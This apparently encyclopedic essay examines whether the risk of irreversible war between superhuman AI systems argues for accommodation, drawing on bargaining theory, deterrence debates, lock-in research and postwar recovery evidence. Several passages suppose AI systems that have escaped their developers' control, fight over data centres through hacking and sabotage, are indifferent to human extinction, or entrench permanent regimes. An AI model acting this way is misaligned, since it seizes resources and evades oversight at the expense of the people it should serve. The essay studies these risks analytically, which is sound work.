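# Irreversible conflict between superhuman AI systems as a reason for accommodation

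## What is the argument, and what does it take for granted?

Advanced AI systems may bargain over things of great value, and bargaining sometimes fails. Some researchers worry most about superhuman AI systems, which outperform the best humans at most tasks relevant to strategy. War between two of them could destroy so much, or fix its outcome so firmly, that nobody could ever reverse the result. If that is true, there is a case for accommodation, which means giving a rival part of what it wants, or declining to threaten it, to lower the chance of war. Others think rivalry between great powers is the better guide and would rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack or demand by threatening harm that the other side believes will follow.

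Two AI systems might claim the same group of data centres, and each could try to take them by force, for example by breaking into the other's networks and sabotaging its power supply. One system might act for a government that runs a national AI project, for a company, or only for itself if its developers have lost control of it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists the allocation of computing power among stakeholders as one thing AI systems may bargain over, and also mentions diplomacy between national projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. Much of the thinking behind the case for accommodation comes from this group.

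Whom the systems serve affects the risk of conflict less than one might expect. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments came to the brink of total nuclear war even though they would have thought it a moral catastrophe. Torges suggests that both would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war. Even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might still have gone to war, because many deals can be better than war and each side may hold out for a different one.

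### Why two sides fight when both could do better

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of why war is puzzling. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever outcome the war would produce.

In Fearon's example, two sides contest a prize worth 100, which here is the data centres. Either side can start a war, which costs each side 20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30 to each side. Neither should accept less than 30, but both would do better with a 50–50 or 35–65 split than by fighting. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war, and here it runs from 30 to 70. More generally, if side A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares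 of the prize, A's share can lie anywhere between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The width of that range equals the two sides' losses from fighting added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If each side would lose 45, the range runs from 5 to 95. This is the simplest reason for thinking that two sides can avoid a terrible war. It also gives them more to bargain over, because each side's best possible deal is 90 better than the worst it would accept.

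Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, which rational opponents know exists even if their estimates of it differ. Neither side can like gambling for its own sake, so each must value half the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. And the prize must be divisible. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, worries about the second assumption because an AI system might come out of training with a taste for risk, or with spite, if the training rewarded it for beating others rather than for doing well. Either trait would shrink the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. In most cases, though, some such deal should exist, and the question is why costly conflict happens, meaning a dispute that ends in an outcome every party likes less than some settlement they could have reached.

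One explanation is that each side has private information about its own strength or willingness to fight. In the example, if both are certain of victory, each values war at 80 and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Even without certainty, the range of acceptable divisions disappears once each puts its own chances above 70 per cent. Sharing information may not solve this, because a side that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate, as Fearon stresses, and its rival knows it. Honest disclosure can also be dangerous, since a system that proves its strength by revealing an undiscovered flaw in its rival's software shows the rival what to repair.

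A commitment problem arises when a settlement would suit both sides but one of them would have reason to break it later. Suppose the odds are even today, but one side is about to finish a new generation of chips and would have a 90% chance of winning a war next year. The other side would then value war at 10 − 20 = −10 and would have to accept almost any terms, whereas today it can get 50 − 20 = 30 by fighting. The rising side would promise it 40 for ever, which leaves both better off than war. But nothing would make the rising side keep that promise next year, so the other side may attack now.

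Fearon's third cause of war was indivisible issues, such as which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, but he found it less convincing than the other two. States can usually pay compensation, link one issue to another or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because the loser of a lottery can still fight.

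Writers on AI conflict tend to list incompatible demands as the third cause instead. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before either finds out, and the demands then total 120 per cent. Neither system has been stupid, since each judged it likely enough that the other would demand less. Superhuman AI systems may find ways round the other two causes, for instance by letting a rival inspect copies of themselves. But Clifton argues that better ways of making and proving commitments do not remove this one, because a side sometimes has to commit itself before it knows what the other has committed to.

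### Looking threatening and looking weak

Bargaining theory shows that a deal exists and explains why the two sides may miss it. It is less useful to a system that is in the middle of a dispute and has to decide whether to push or yield. The usual starting point for that decision is the spiral model and the deterrence model, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises both.

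In the spiral model, threats cause wars. One side punishes or threatens the other, believing this will make it behave better. The other side, which only wanted security, becomes afraid and arms itself, and the first side concludes that it was too gentle. The mistake to avoid is appearing threatening, which people do easily because they underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks and assume the other side knows they were forced into it.

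On the deterrence model, wars come from the mistake of appearing weak. One side makes concessions to satisfy an aggressive rival, and the rival infers that threats work and makes more of them. When the first side finally refuses to concede more, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far.

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, observes that wars have resulted from both overestimating and underestimating an opponent's hostility. The appeasers of the 1930s misread Hitler, while Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight. Before 1914 British officials argued at length over what Germany wanted, and Jervis thinks we still cannot be sure that the answer they acted on was right. If historians with open archives can't settle the matter, an AI system in a dispute will often have to choose without knowing how hostile its opponent is.

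The MIT notes offer some guidance on when to concede. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is the aggressor. Concessions do less harm when the rival's claim is legitimate, because they set a narrower precedent, and when the rival is weak, because it is less likely to think its threats worked. Conceding is riskier when the resource in dispute is cumulative, meaning that whoever gets it can use it to take more. Computing power looks like a clear case, so handing over some of the data centres to settle the dispute could help the rival take more later.

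The argument has to distinguish accommodation from capitulation, which means giving up so much that one can no longer resist later demands. The size of a concession matters less than its effect on the next round of bargaining. Suppose one side hands over enough chips to raise its rival's chance of winning a war from 50 to 70 per cent. In the next dispute over a prize of 100, the side that gave way values war at 10 instead of 30 after costs, so the rival can push it down to a tenth of the prize. After a few more such concessions, it has nothing left to bargain with. A concession of the same 20 points in money, or in a promise not to build a particular weapon, might have done no such damage, though that depends on the weapon.

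Torges argues that a system built to accept any agreement offered to it would never cause a war by refusing one, but it would be easy to exploit. Developers would therefore probably reject that design, and bargaining could still fail with a less compliant system.

### The five premises

With these pieces in place, the argument can run as follows.

1. War between superhuman AI systems would cause vast losses.
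2. Nobody could ever reverse those losses.
3. The chance of such a war does not shrink enough to compensate for their size.
4. Accommodation lowers that chance.
5. Accommodation does not itself lead to a permanent loss.

Therefore superhuman AI systems, or the people who design them, should lean towards accommodation.

The argument concludes that a system should lean toward accommodation only when the usual considerations for standing firm and giving ground are close, or when nobody can tell which of Jervis's models applies. It does not follow that a system should give way to everyone.

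Premise 2 covers both permanent destruction, meaning losses from war that can never be made good, and permanent victory, meaning a win that no one can ever reverse. Either would be a case of lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. But permanent destruction hurts both sides and so gives both a reason to settle, whereas the prospect of permanent victory can give each side a reason to strike first, because losing would be a catastrophe and winning might be a very good result that removes any need to bargain again. An argument that doesn't distinguish between the two will look stronger than it is.

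Premise 3 is about expected loss, which is the chance of war multiplied by the damage, so showing that war remains possible is not enough to support it. If war becomes a thousand times worse and only ten times rarer, expected losses rise a hundredfold, but they fall if it becomes ten thousand times rarer.

Premise 4 assumes that the spiral model fits the case better than the deterrence model, or at least that it fits often enough. Premise 5 assumes that accommodation stops short of capitulation. It has some support from the Cold War, when, as Jervis notes, each side suffered remarkably little from retreats that it had expected to be damaging and dangerous. The United States feared that defeat in Vietnam would set off a chain of further losses, and in his judgement it did not. But the United States kept its arsenal after that retreat, whereas conceding computing power might come closer to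 giving up an arsenal. Peace can also lock in outcomes by agreement, and a bad treaty could last as long as the results of a bad war. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, contrary to a widely held view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until they have had time to reflect.

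The full argument is a reconstruction. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have advanced parts of it, but none of the works described here sets out all five premises and draws this conclusion. Torges comes closest on premises 1 and 2, warning that bargaining failure could end in human extinction or worse and that highly destructive weapons might leave no second chance to negotiate. Clifton supports premise 3 by arguing that great capability would not be enough to prevent damaging conflict, but does not estimate how likely such conflict is. The Center's *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* makes a broader claim close to premise 4, that designing powerful AI systems to be more cooperative is among the most promising ways to prevent extreme suffering.

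Torges's article gives a separate reason for appealing to designers. Developers today can hardly tell which bargaining rules will favour whom, but they can see that everyone gains from avoiding catastrophe. They may therefore find it easier to agree than the systems they build, each of which may know exactly what it would lose under a given rule.

DiGiovanni would resist the last step, or at least a crude form of it. Because a system that lowers its demands becomes easier to exploit, DiGiovanni prefers remedies that leave each side's demands unchanged and make failure to agree less damaging. For example, two systems might agree to simulate a war if they cannot settle, and to honour the result. Each could then bargain as hard as before without destroying any data centres. If such arrangements prove workable, part of the case for accommodation goes away, since the systems could avoid the damage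 without lowering their demands.

On the rival view, premises 1 and 2 give reason to reject premise 3. Jervis wrote in 1988 that because American and Soviet leaders knew how destructive a war would be, it was hard to see how the kinds of error that led to past wars could do so again. In *The Causes of Intense War*, Van Evera records the general hypothesis, less popular than its opposite, that destructive weapons produce mutual deterrence and so prevent destructive war. Applied to superhuman AI systems, this view implies that each would foresee the catastrophe and stay well clear of it, provided it believed the other would fight back. Accommodation would then weaken the belief that keeps the peace, and premise 4 would also be false. But Jervis allowed that leaders might still mistake a dangerous policy for a safe one, or decide late in a crisis that war is coming anyway and that striking first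 is the only way to limit the damage.

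## What could a war between superhuman AI systems destroy or settle for good?

Premise 2 requires a war to cause permanent harm, not just extensive damage. People can usually rebuild cities and factories, and AI systems could presumably do it faster. The main candidates for permanent harm are the destruction of humanity, the resources that the two sides use up by fighting or arming, and the suffering that one side inflicts to carry out a threat.

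### Human extinction

A war between two AI systems could kill everyone even if neither wanted that, because humans need breathable air and regular harvests, whereas the machines need electricity and spare parts. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) discusses how natural disasters would affect a civilisation run by AI. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because they throw up enough dust to block the sun for a few years, which kills plants and then the animals that eat them. An AI civilisation could survive this on nuclear power or stored energy, and it would be immune to biological pandemics. It could also survive smoke from burning cities or an engineered virus, so weapons that wiped out humanity might leave both combatants running.

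Permanent destruction is a weaker reason for peace when it falls on bystanders. The bargaining range is only as wide as the two sides' own losses, so bystanders' deaths widen it only if at least one side cares about them. Systems loyal to human governments would care a great deal. Systems that had escaped human control might not, in which case the risk of human extinction would give humans a strong reason to want a settlement but give the systems no reason to reach one.

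The long-run loss from human extinction depends on who, if anyone, comes next. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if all life on Earth ended. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. Someone who expected the replacements to be as good as humanity might value preventing extinction 75 per cent less than someone who hadn't considered them.

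If a war between AI systems destroyed humanity, an AI civilisation might replace it. MacAskill expects that an AI which killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. That would not console people who value humanity in particular or who care mainly about those alive now. For people who care about the total amount of happiness or knowledge in the universe, it matters whether the AI civilisation would contain any. MacAskill suspects most readers will think it would be worse than a human one, but there is very little evidence about what it would be like.

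### Lost time and endless arming

The winner of a war can replace chips and power stations but cannot get back the years it spent fighting. Because the universe is expanding, every year of delay puts more of it permanently out of reach, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *Liberalism Forever*, their defence of markets and democracy as the best way to govern the far future.

Most people would not mind losing a few distant galaxies. The loss matters on views that are linear in resources, meaning that twice as many galaxies are twice as good, and that count the far future as much as the present. Even on those views, it is a small share of the total. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years it will be impossible to travel to more than a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. If galaxies slipped out of reach at an even rate until then, a ten-year war would lose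 about one part in 15 billion. Even if the current rate were a hundred times faster, the loss would be one part in 150 million. A system with linear values should therefore care far more about who wins than about how long the war takes, and should readily accept a ten-year delay for a one-in-a-million better chance of controlling everything.

An arms race that never ends is a bigger worry. If two powers each spend a fifth of their resources on weapons for as long as they exist, a fifth of everything they have is lost even if they never fight. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), describes a future in which military competition between digital societies fills most of the galaxy with beings that do little except strive for resources. The powers could end the arms race at any time by agreeing to disarm, so it becomes permanent only if the competition has already eliminated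 everyone who would want to. The waste comes from failing to settle the conflict rather than from war itself, so a short war with a clear winner might waste less than a long armed peace.

### Threats that somebody carries out

Extortion means threatening harm that one would otherwise have no reason to inflict, to obtain a concession. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice gains nothing from cruelty itself, but she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If she has bound herself to carry out the threat, and Bob has bound himself never to give in, the animals suffer and neither Alice nor Bob gains. This is DiGiovanni's problem of incompatible demands, with a much worse result. Between AI systems, the victims might be digital minds,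 which one side could create in huge numbers for the purpose.

Nobody can undo suffering that has already happened, but people disagree about whether enough happiness elsewhere can make up for it. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources goes into carrying out threats and the rest into good things. If a unit of resources does as much harm when used for threats as it does good otherwise, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 instead of 100. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the harm could be that large either because the correct moral view gives suffering more weight than happiness, or because terrible things take far fewer resources to create than anything good enough to compensate.

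Some moral views limit how good a future can be. If such a view adds the good and the bad together before applying the limit, and doesn't weigh the bad very heavily, a few executed threats make little difference because there is more than enough good to offset them. If it counts them separately, the good stops adding up at the limit while the bad keeps accumulating. If the bad has an equal limit, a large civilisation would probably reach both, for a total of zero. If the bad has no limit, the total would probably be negative. This is why Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* treats threats as something that could leave the future worse than an empty one.

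Of the routes to permanent destruction, executed threats have the largest possible downside and the thinnest evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that they have not researched the subject much, and that public writing on it is very limited, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. Their gloomier conclusions assume that executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of future resources, so a reader who thinks the fraction would be close to zero can reject those conclusions.

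### Why the damage might be limited

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if an AI system stored backups of its software, and whatever else it needs to recover, in many places across the Earth and eventually in space, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy it. No human government can back up its population this way. An AI system that lost half its data centres could restart in the other half, though it might lose what it had learned since the last backup.

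In a war, though, an enemy can deliberately look for one attack that reaches every copy, because identical copies have the same security flaws. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how little control a stable regime would need, because some hacks might do worldwide damage if power is sufficiently centralised.

Weapons may also be precise, and each side has a reason to want them to be. Both systems want the data centres they are fighting over, so each would rather take over the machines than blow them up. Breaking into a network and cutting its power would disable the machines with little lasting harm. But a side that is about to lose the data centres may prefer to wreck them rather than let its rival use them in the next attack. Backups also make precision less useful to a side that wants a conclusive result, because a rival with copies in fifty places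 will come back unless the attacker hits all fifty.

Humans would benefit if the AI systems used precise weapons and fought over assets that humans also need. But humans have no backups, and many live near power stations, which could be targets. Such a war therefore looks more likely to permanently destroy humanity than the AI systems.

### How a victory could last for millions of years

A victory can be permanent without much destruction, because the winner only has to keep what it has won. No human ruler has managed to do that forever, but *AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest argument that AI could make it possible.

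Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if an extremely well-informed observer would have been notably uncertain beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, but afterwards would give far fewer outcomes more than a trivial probability. Examples include human extinction, and independent groups setting off to colonise space in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as the point where key aspects of civilisation become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who counts as able to make a change. For example, rulers who have designed themselves never to want a different policy could still, in some sense, adopt one.

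They make three claims, all of which assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human:

1. It will be possible to preserve very detailed descriptions of values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, it will be feasible to build institutions out of AI systems that competently pursue those values until something outside stops them, or until the values themselves imply stopping.
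3. Such an institution could last for millions of years at least, and perhaps trillions, if the great majority of economic and military powers jointly created it and made it strong enough to fend off outside threats.

These claims are about what is feasible, and the three authors say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They think human-level AI would be enough.

A regime that wants to last has to preserve its values. Written constitutions do this poorly because they don't cover situations their drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the values in a mind, which could be a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that has spent a long time going through hard cases with the founders. When a new dilemma came up, the regime could run the stored mind and ask it. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the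 Supreme Court interpret the US Constitution.

The stored mind must not decay, and the standard engineering solution is to keep several copies, compare them, and go with the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong between one check and the next, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk roughly thirtyfold. The same method protects calculations if several machines perform every step. It fails when one event damages all the copies together, so they have to be far apart.

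Perfect storage doesn't prevent values from changing, because a system has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns may change what it wants. Human values seem to be a mix of habits and intuitions that experience can shift, and AI values may be similar. To counter this, the regime could regularly reset its working systems to a thoroughly tested earlier state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order and let them argue. If their verdicts depended on the order, it would know something had gone wrong. Long-running systems could have supervisors that knew less about the job but could veto anything catastrophic. If some argument kept corrupting the copies, the regime could prevent them from hearing it, in the extreme by ending philosophy or even all technological progress.

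To guard against challengers, a regime with overwhelming economic strength could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else and assign one to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that this would be affordable. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight high-end chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, and they expected the price to fall a long way. Much less surveillance might be enough, because the regime would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space that it did not yet control.

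### Why past regimes fell

No state has lasted anything like a million years, which seems to be evidence against all this. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought regimes down and argue that each might disappear.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious threat to a regime's survival. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost the war. Foreigners can also undermine a regime just by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were plainly richer and happier. A government that ruled the whole world would face neither threat.

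Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. It isn't clear how much this matters. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, whereas Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. AI systems do not age, and medicine may one day stop humans from ageing too. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan argues that totalitarian states that coexist with others must either expose their future leaders to demoralising ideas from outside or fall dangerously behind. A regime that had defeated all its rivals would no longer face that dilemma.

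New technology can change which values succeed. Agriculture favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once there was nothing important left to invent. They might stop much sooner if the regime were so far ahead that no invention could let a weak faction overtake it.

Rebellions succeed when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. Loyal AI soldiers would not change sides, and a large enough gap in strength would prevent the rebels from winning by force.

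The authors think their arguments about storing information and fending off disruption are solid. They are less sure about building AI systems that hold the intended values and preventing those values from drifting. They know of no specific, credible objection to complete stability, but they admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. A dominant regime would have an easier task than today's AI developers, because it could ban competing systems and then use slow, expensive methods to check its own. An AI system that won a war on its own behalf could staff the regime with copies of itself, though that might fail if each copy cared mainly about its own survival.

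They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, since that is compatible with complete stagnation. Aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They regard the weaker conclusion, that there is at least a 20 per cent chance this is possible, as fairly robust.

### Would such a regime rot?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks supporters of lock-in have confused living for ever with staying the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software consistently decays even though it doesn't die.

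Hanson explains the decay in *Will World Government Rot?* Programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware haphazardly, so once-separate parts come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work than the last, until someone replaces the program. Legal systems become tangled similarly, although a ruler such as Justinian occasionally simplifies them. Older firms grow more slowly, and Hanson cites a 2023 survival analysis by Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more fragile with age.

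Regular resets partly solve this problem. Software decays because people keep modifying it, and a program that nobody modifies will keep doing what it did before. But it will suit the world less as the world changes, so a regime has to either update its systems and risk this decay or stop the world from changing. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a regime might do the latter. Only a regime without serious rivals can do so, because any other regime that stops improving will lose to one that hasn't.

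Hanson adds that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would meet aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are what would most likely disrupt an otherwise permanent regime. But a billion years is effectively permanent for anyone deciding whether to go to war.

He has since conceded that not every world government has to decay, though this is still far from accepting that one side could win a war and make the result permanent. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he admits that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a competent world government with bad values. He reached it by imagining a government that uses futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies through betting markets, to pursue some widely shared sacred goal.

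### Would a war leave anyone dominant?

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, starts from an institution that already has what it calls uncontested military and economic dominance. Goldstein and Salib object that no entity in history has had such dominance, and they see no obvious path to it, at least if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, whose elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. In the paper by Finnveden and colleagues, the third claim is that most of the world's powers set up the institution by agreement. For the argument for accommodation to work, a war would have to establish that kind of dominance instead.

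Many wars between AI systems would not end in permanent victory. If two systems fight and a third stays out, the winner may come out weaker than the bystander. If the two are evenly matched, as in the earlier data centre example, they may ruin each other. Backups also make a defeated rival hard to get rid of, just as they make a stable regime hard to destroy. A war that does limited damage is therefore somewhat less likely to bring permanent victory, because the loser can recover more easily. The winner might be able to prevent a recovery without finding every backup. A stored copy can do nothing without a computer to run on, so controlling the chip factories and the large data centres could be enough.

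The usual explanation of how one side becomes dominant is that it gets far enough ahead in AI. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months in developing AI that automates research could become equivalent to several centuries of scientific progress. MacAskill likewise expects that one country or alliance would probably turn a small lead into a decisive one. Hanson is sceptical of such sudden take-offs, and he thinks nothing else MacAskill has described comes close to producing a permanent ruler. Either way, this explanation attributes dominance mainly to the lead rather than to war. A side that is centuries ahead would win quickly or get its way without fighting. A long war between equals would probably be more destructive, but it is also less likely to leave a winner who can keep power permanently.

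MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" partly fills this gap. A winner that can secure its position for ten years can use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more, so it does not need the means to rule for ever on the day the war ends. Each step could fail, however. Passing a million years would take seventeen such periods, and if each had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting through them all would be about 42 per cent. To do much better, the regime has to become more secure over time, which MacAskill expects because the technology for entrenching power would keep improving.

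He also estimates how likely permanent effects are, which Finnveden and colleagues mostly do not. He thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. These include concentrated power, the settlement of space and AI-enforced institutions, and several of them could happen without a war.

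Goldstein and Salib doubt that an early advantage has to last. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib argue that trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and that an owner who hoards them gives everyone else a reason to invent substitutes. This is a fair reply to worries about companies getting rich first. It works less well against a military victor because, unlike Standard Oil, a system that had beaten all its rivals would have no government above it that could break it up.

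### A peace could be permanent too

Two powers might settle the future for good without ever fighting. MacAskill describes how two countries could make a treaty that binds them indefinitely. They would train an AI system to understand the treaty and have the goal of enforcing it, store copies of the system in several places, and make all military and police AI in both countries loyal to the treaty. Each country would have to verify that the other had done this, which would require understanding the inner workings of AI systems much better than anyone does now.

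Such a treaty would solve the rising power's commitment problem, because the AI system would make that power keep its promises. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise and give those systems the military strength to enforce it. Karnofsky imagines the major powers dividing up the galaxy and promising never to encroach on one another. They might not need a treaty if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, because whoever held a star system at the start could then keep it.

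Concessions in this kind of settlement could be as permanent as a defeat. A side that gives up 70 per cent of the prize would not get it back, and the two powers might also agree to shut out everyone who wasn't part of the negotiations. The irreversibility of war therefore favours accommodation only if the war's permanent results would be worse than the settlement's. They often would be, because war adds destruction and can leave one side with nothing, but this depends on the terms of the settlement.

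It isn't clear to Goldstein and Salib why bargainers would prefer AI-backed deals that last much longer than existing commitments, since contracts, laws and elections already let people commit themselves to different degrees and for different lengths of time. MacAskill also acknowledges that the treaties both sides want need not last indefinitely. But a power that expects its rival to overtake it has a reason to want an indefinite treaty, because the stronger side could attack once a temporary one expired.

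## How lasting were the results of past great-power wars?

Germany lost a world war in 1918 and was strong enough to start another in 1939. It lost that one too, and within about twenty years its western half had the largest economy in western Europe. If the results of wars between superhuman AI systems were also reversed over time, premise 2 would be false. But some states lost a war and never recovered, and an economy can recover even when the government that ran it never returns.

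### How quickly economies recover

In *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977), the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared what countries produced after the two world wars with projections based on their pre-war growth. Winners stayed fairly close to their projections, while losers fell far below theirs, then grew unusually fast and caught up after 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor. Miguel and Roland note in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (2011) that this held for both socialist and capitalist economies.

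The usual explanation for fast postwar recovery is that bombs destroy machines and buildings but spare most of the people who know how to use them. When capital is scarce, each new machine adds a lot to output, so investment pays well and growth speeds up. If a war cuts an economy to half its projected size, and the economy then grows four percentage points a year faster than projected, it catches up in about eighteen years.

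The result is based on only two wars and depends on the projections being accurate. Organski and Kugler also measured economic output rather than political control. West Germany and Japan recovered economically, but under constitutions that their conquerors had approved or, in Japan's case, largely written.

Comparisons within a country are cleaner, because bombers hit some places and spared others. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, followed 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted and killed about 300,000 people, but roughly four in five of the 303 cities were almost undamaged. Davis and Weinstein measured how much of the relative size cities lost between 1940 and 1947 they had regained by 1960. Cities shrink for other reasons too, so the study used only the part of the loss that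 deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. A coefficient of 0 would mean the loss was permanent, and −1 would mean a full recovery. The estimate was −1.05, or −0.76 after allowing for each city's growth before the war. By 1965 the adjusted estimate had reached −1.03.

Much of this recovery was refugees going home. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1 per cent of residents. Returning refugees can't explain the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21 and 8.5 per cent of the population. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little later than most. In *The economic dynamics of city structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) found that even Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years. Their model also allows an outcome in which the centre never recovers, since a ruined centre is worth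 returning to only if other people return as well.

All these results are about relative size. If the war had permanently shrunk every Japanese city by a tenth, Davis and Weinstein's method would not have detected the loss.

*Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a post on the Broadstreet blog, describes a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm in which West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, while East German cities followed a different path. Allied bombers had hit cities in both halves of Germany, but the two halves then lived under very different governments. The war's political result may therefore have mattered more for these cities in the long run than the physical damage.

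Vietnam is a harder test because it was far poorer than Japan or Germany, and American bombs in that war weighed at least three times the total for the Second World War. About 70 per cent of that weight fell on a tenth of the 584 districts that Miguel and Roland compared. American planners might have chosen districts that were already poor or rich, so Miguel and Roland predicted bombing from a district's distance to the 17th parallel. Foreign powers had negotiated this border between North and South in 1954, and some of the heaviest fighting later took place near it. Miguel and Roland estimated that going from no bombing to the average amount raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, when the average rate was 41 per cent. The plausible range was from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Extra government investment in the heavily bombed regions probably helped them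 recover.

The method compares districts with one another, so it can't show whether the war made the whole country poorer. In 2005 income per head was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, which had not suffered the same war. Miguel and Roland present this gap as suggestive but speculative. In a *Corrigendum* (2023) they reported that they had placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north, and that correcting this left their findings largely unchanged.

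Le Thy Ha (2026), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts*, compares villages in South Vietnam instead of districts and finds much greater lasting harm. The Americans gave each village a security score and rounded it, so a village just below a cut-off got more air strikes in the next quarter than a nearly identical village just above it. In 2018, people in villages with average bombing had incomes more than 50 per cent lower than they would otherwise have had. This was true even of people born after the war, who were also 10 percentage points more likely to do low-skilled work. An effect this large is surprising, especially because Le Thy Ha finds no lasting effect on education. But a few ruined villages among thriving ones could easily go unnoticed in a district average. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) also describes lasting effects of war that have held back growth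 in Laos, which is still one of the world's poorest countries.

Even Le Thy Ha expects the damage to jobs to fade after 1.3 to 1.6 generations. That is terrible for the people who live through it, but premise 2 requires permanent losses. Deaths are permanent, though they don't show up in figures for cities and districts because newcomers replace the dead. The world's Jewish population, for example, is still smaller than it was in 1939.

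### States that died and states that came back

The survival of a defeated state is better evidence of whether the victory was permanent than its economic recovery, since the winner may own the recovered economy.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She found that 66 of 207 states had died by 2000, most of them violently, according to Kinstler's Hebrew essay *How States Die* (2026). The 207 appear to be all the states that existed at any time since 1816. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) reports that nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer exist.

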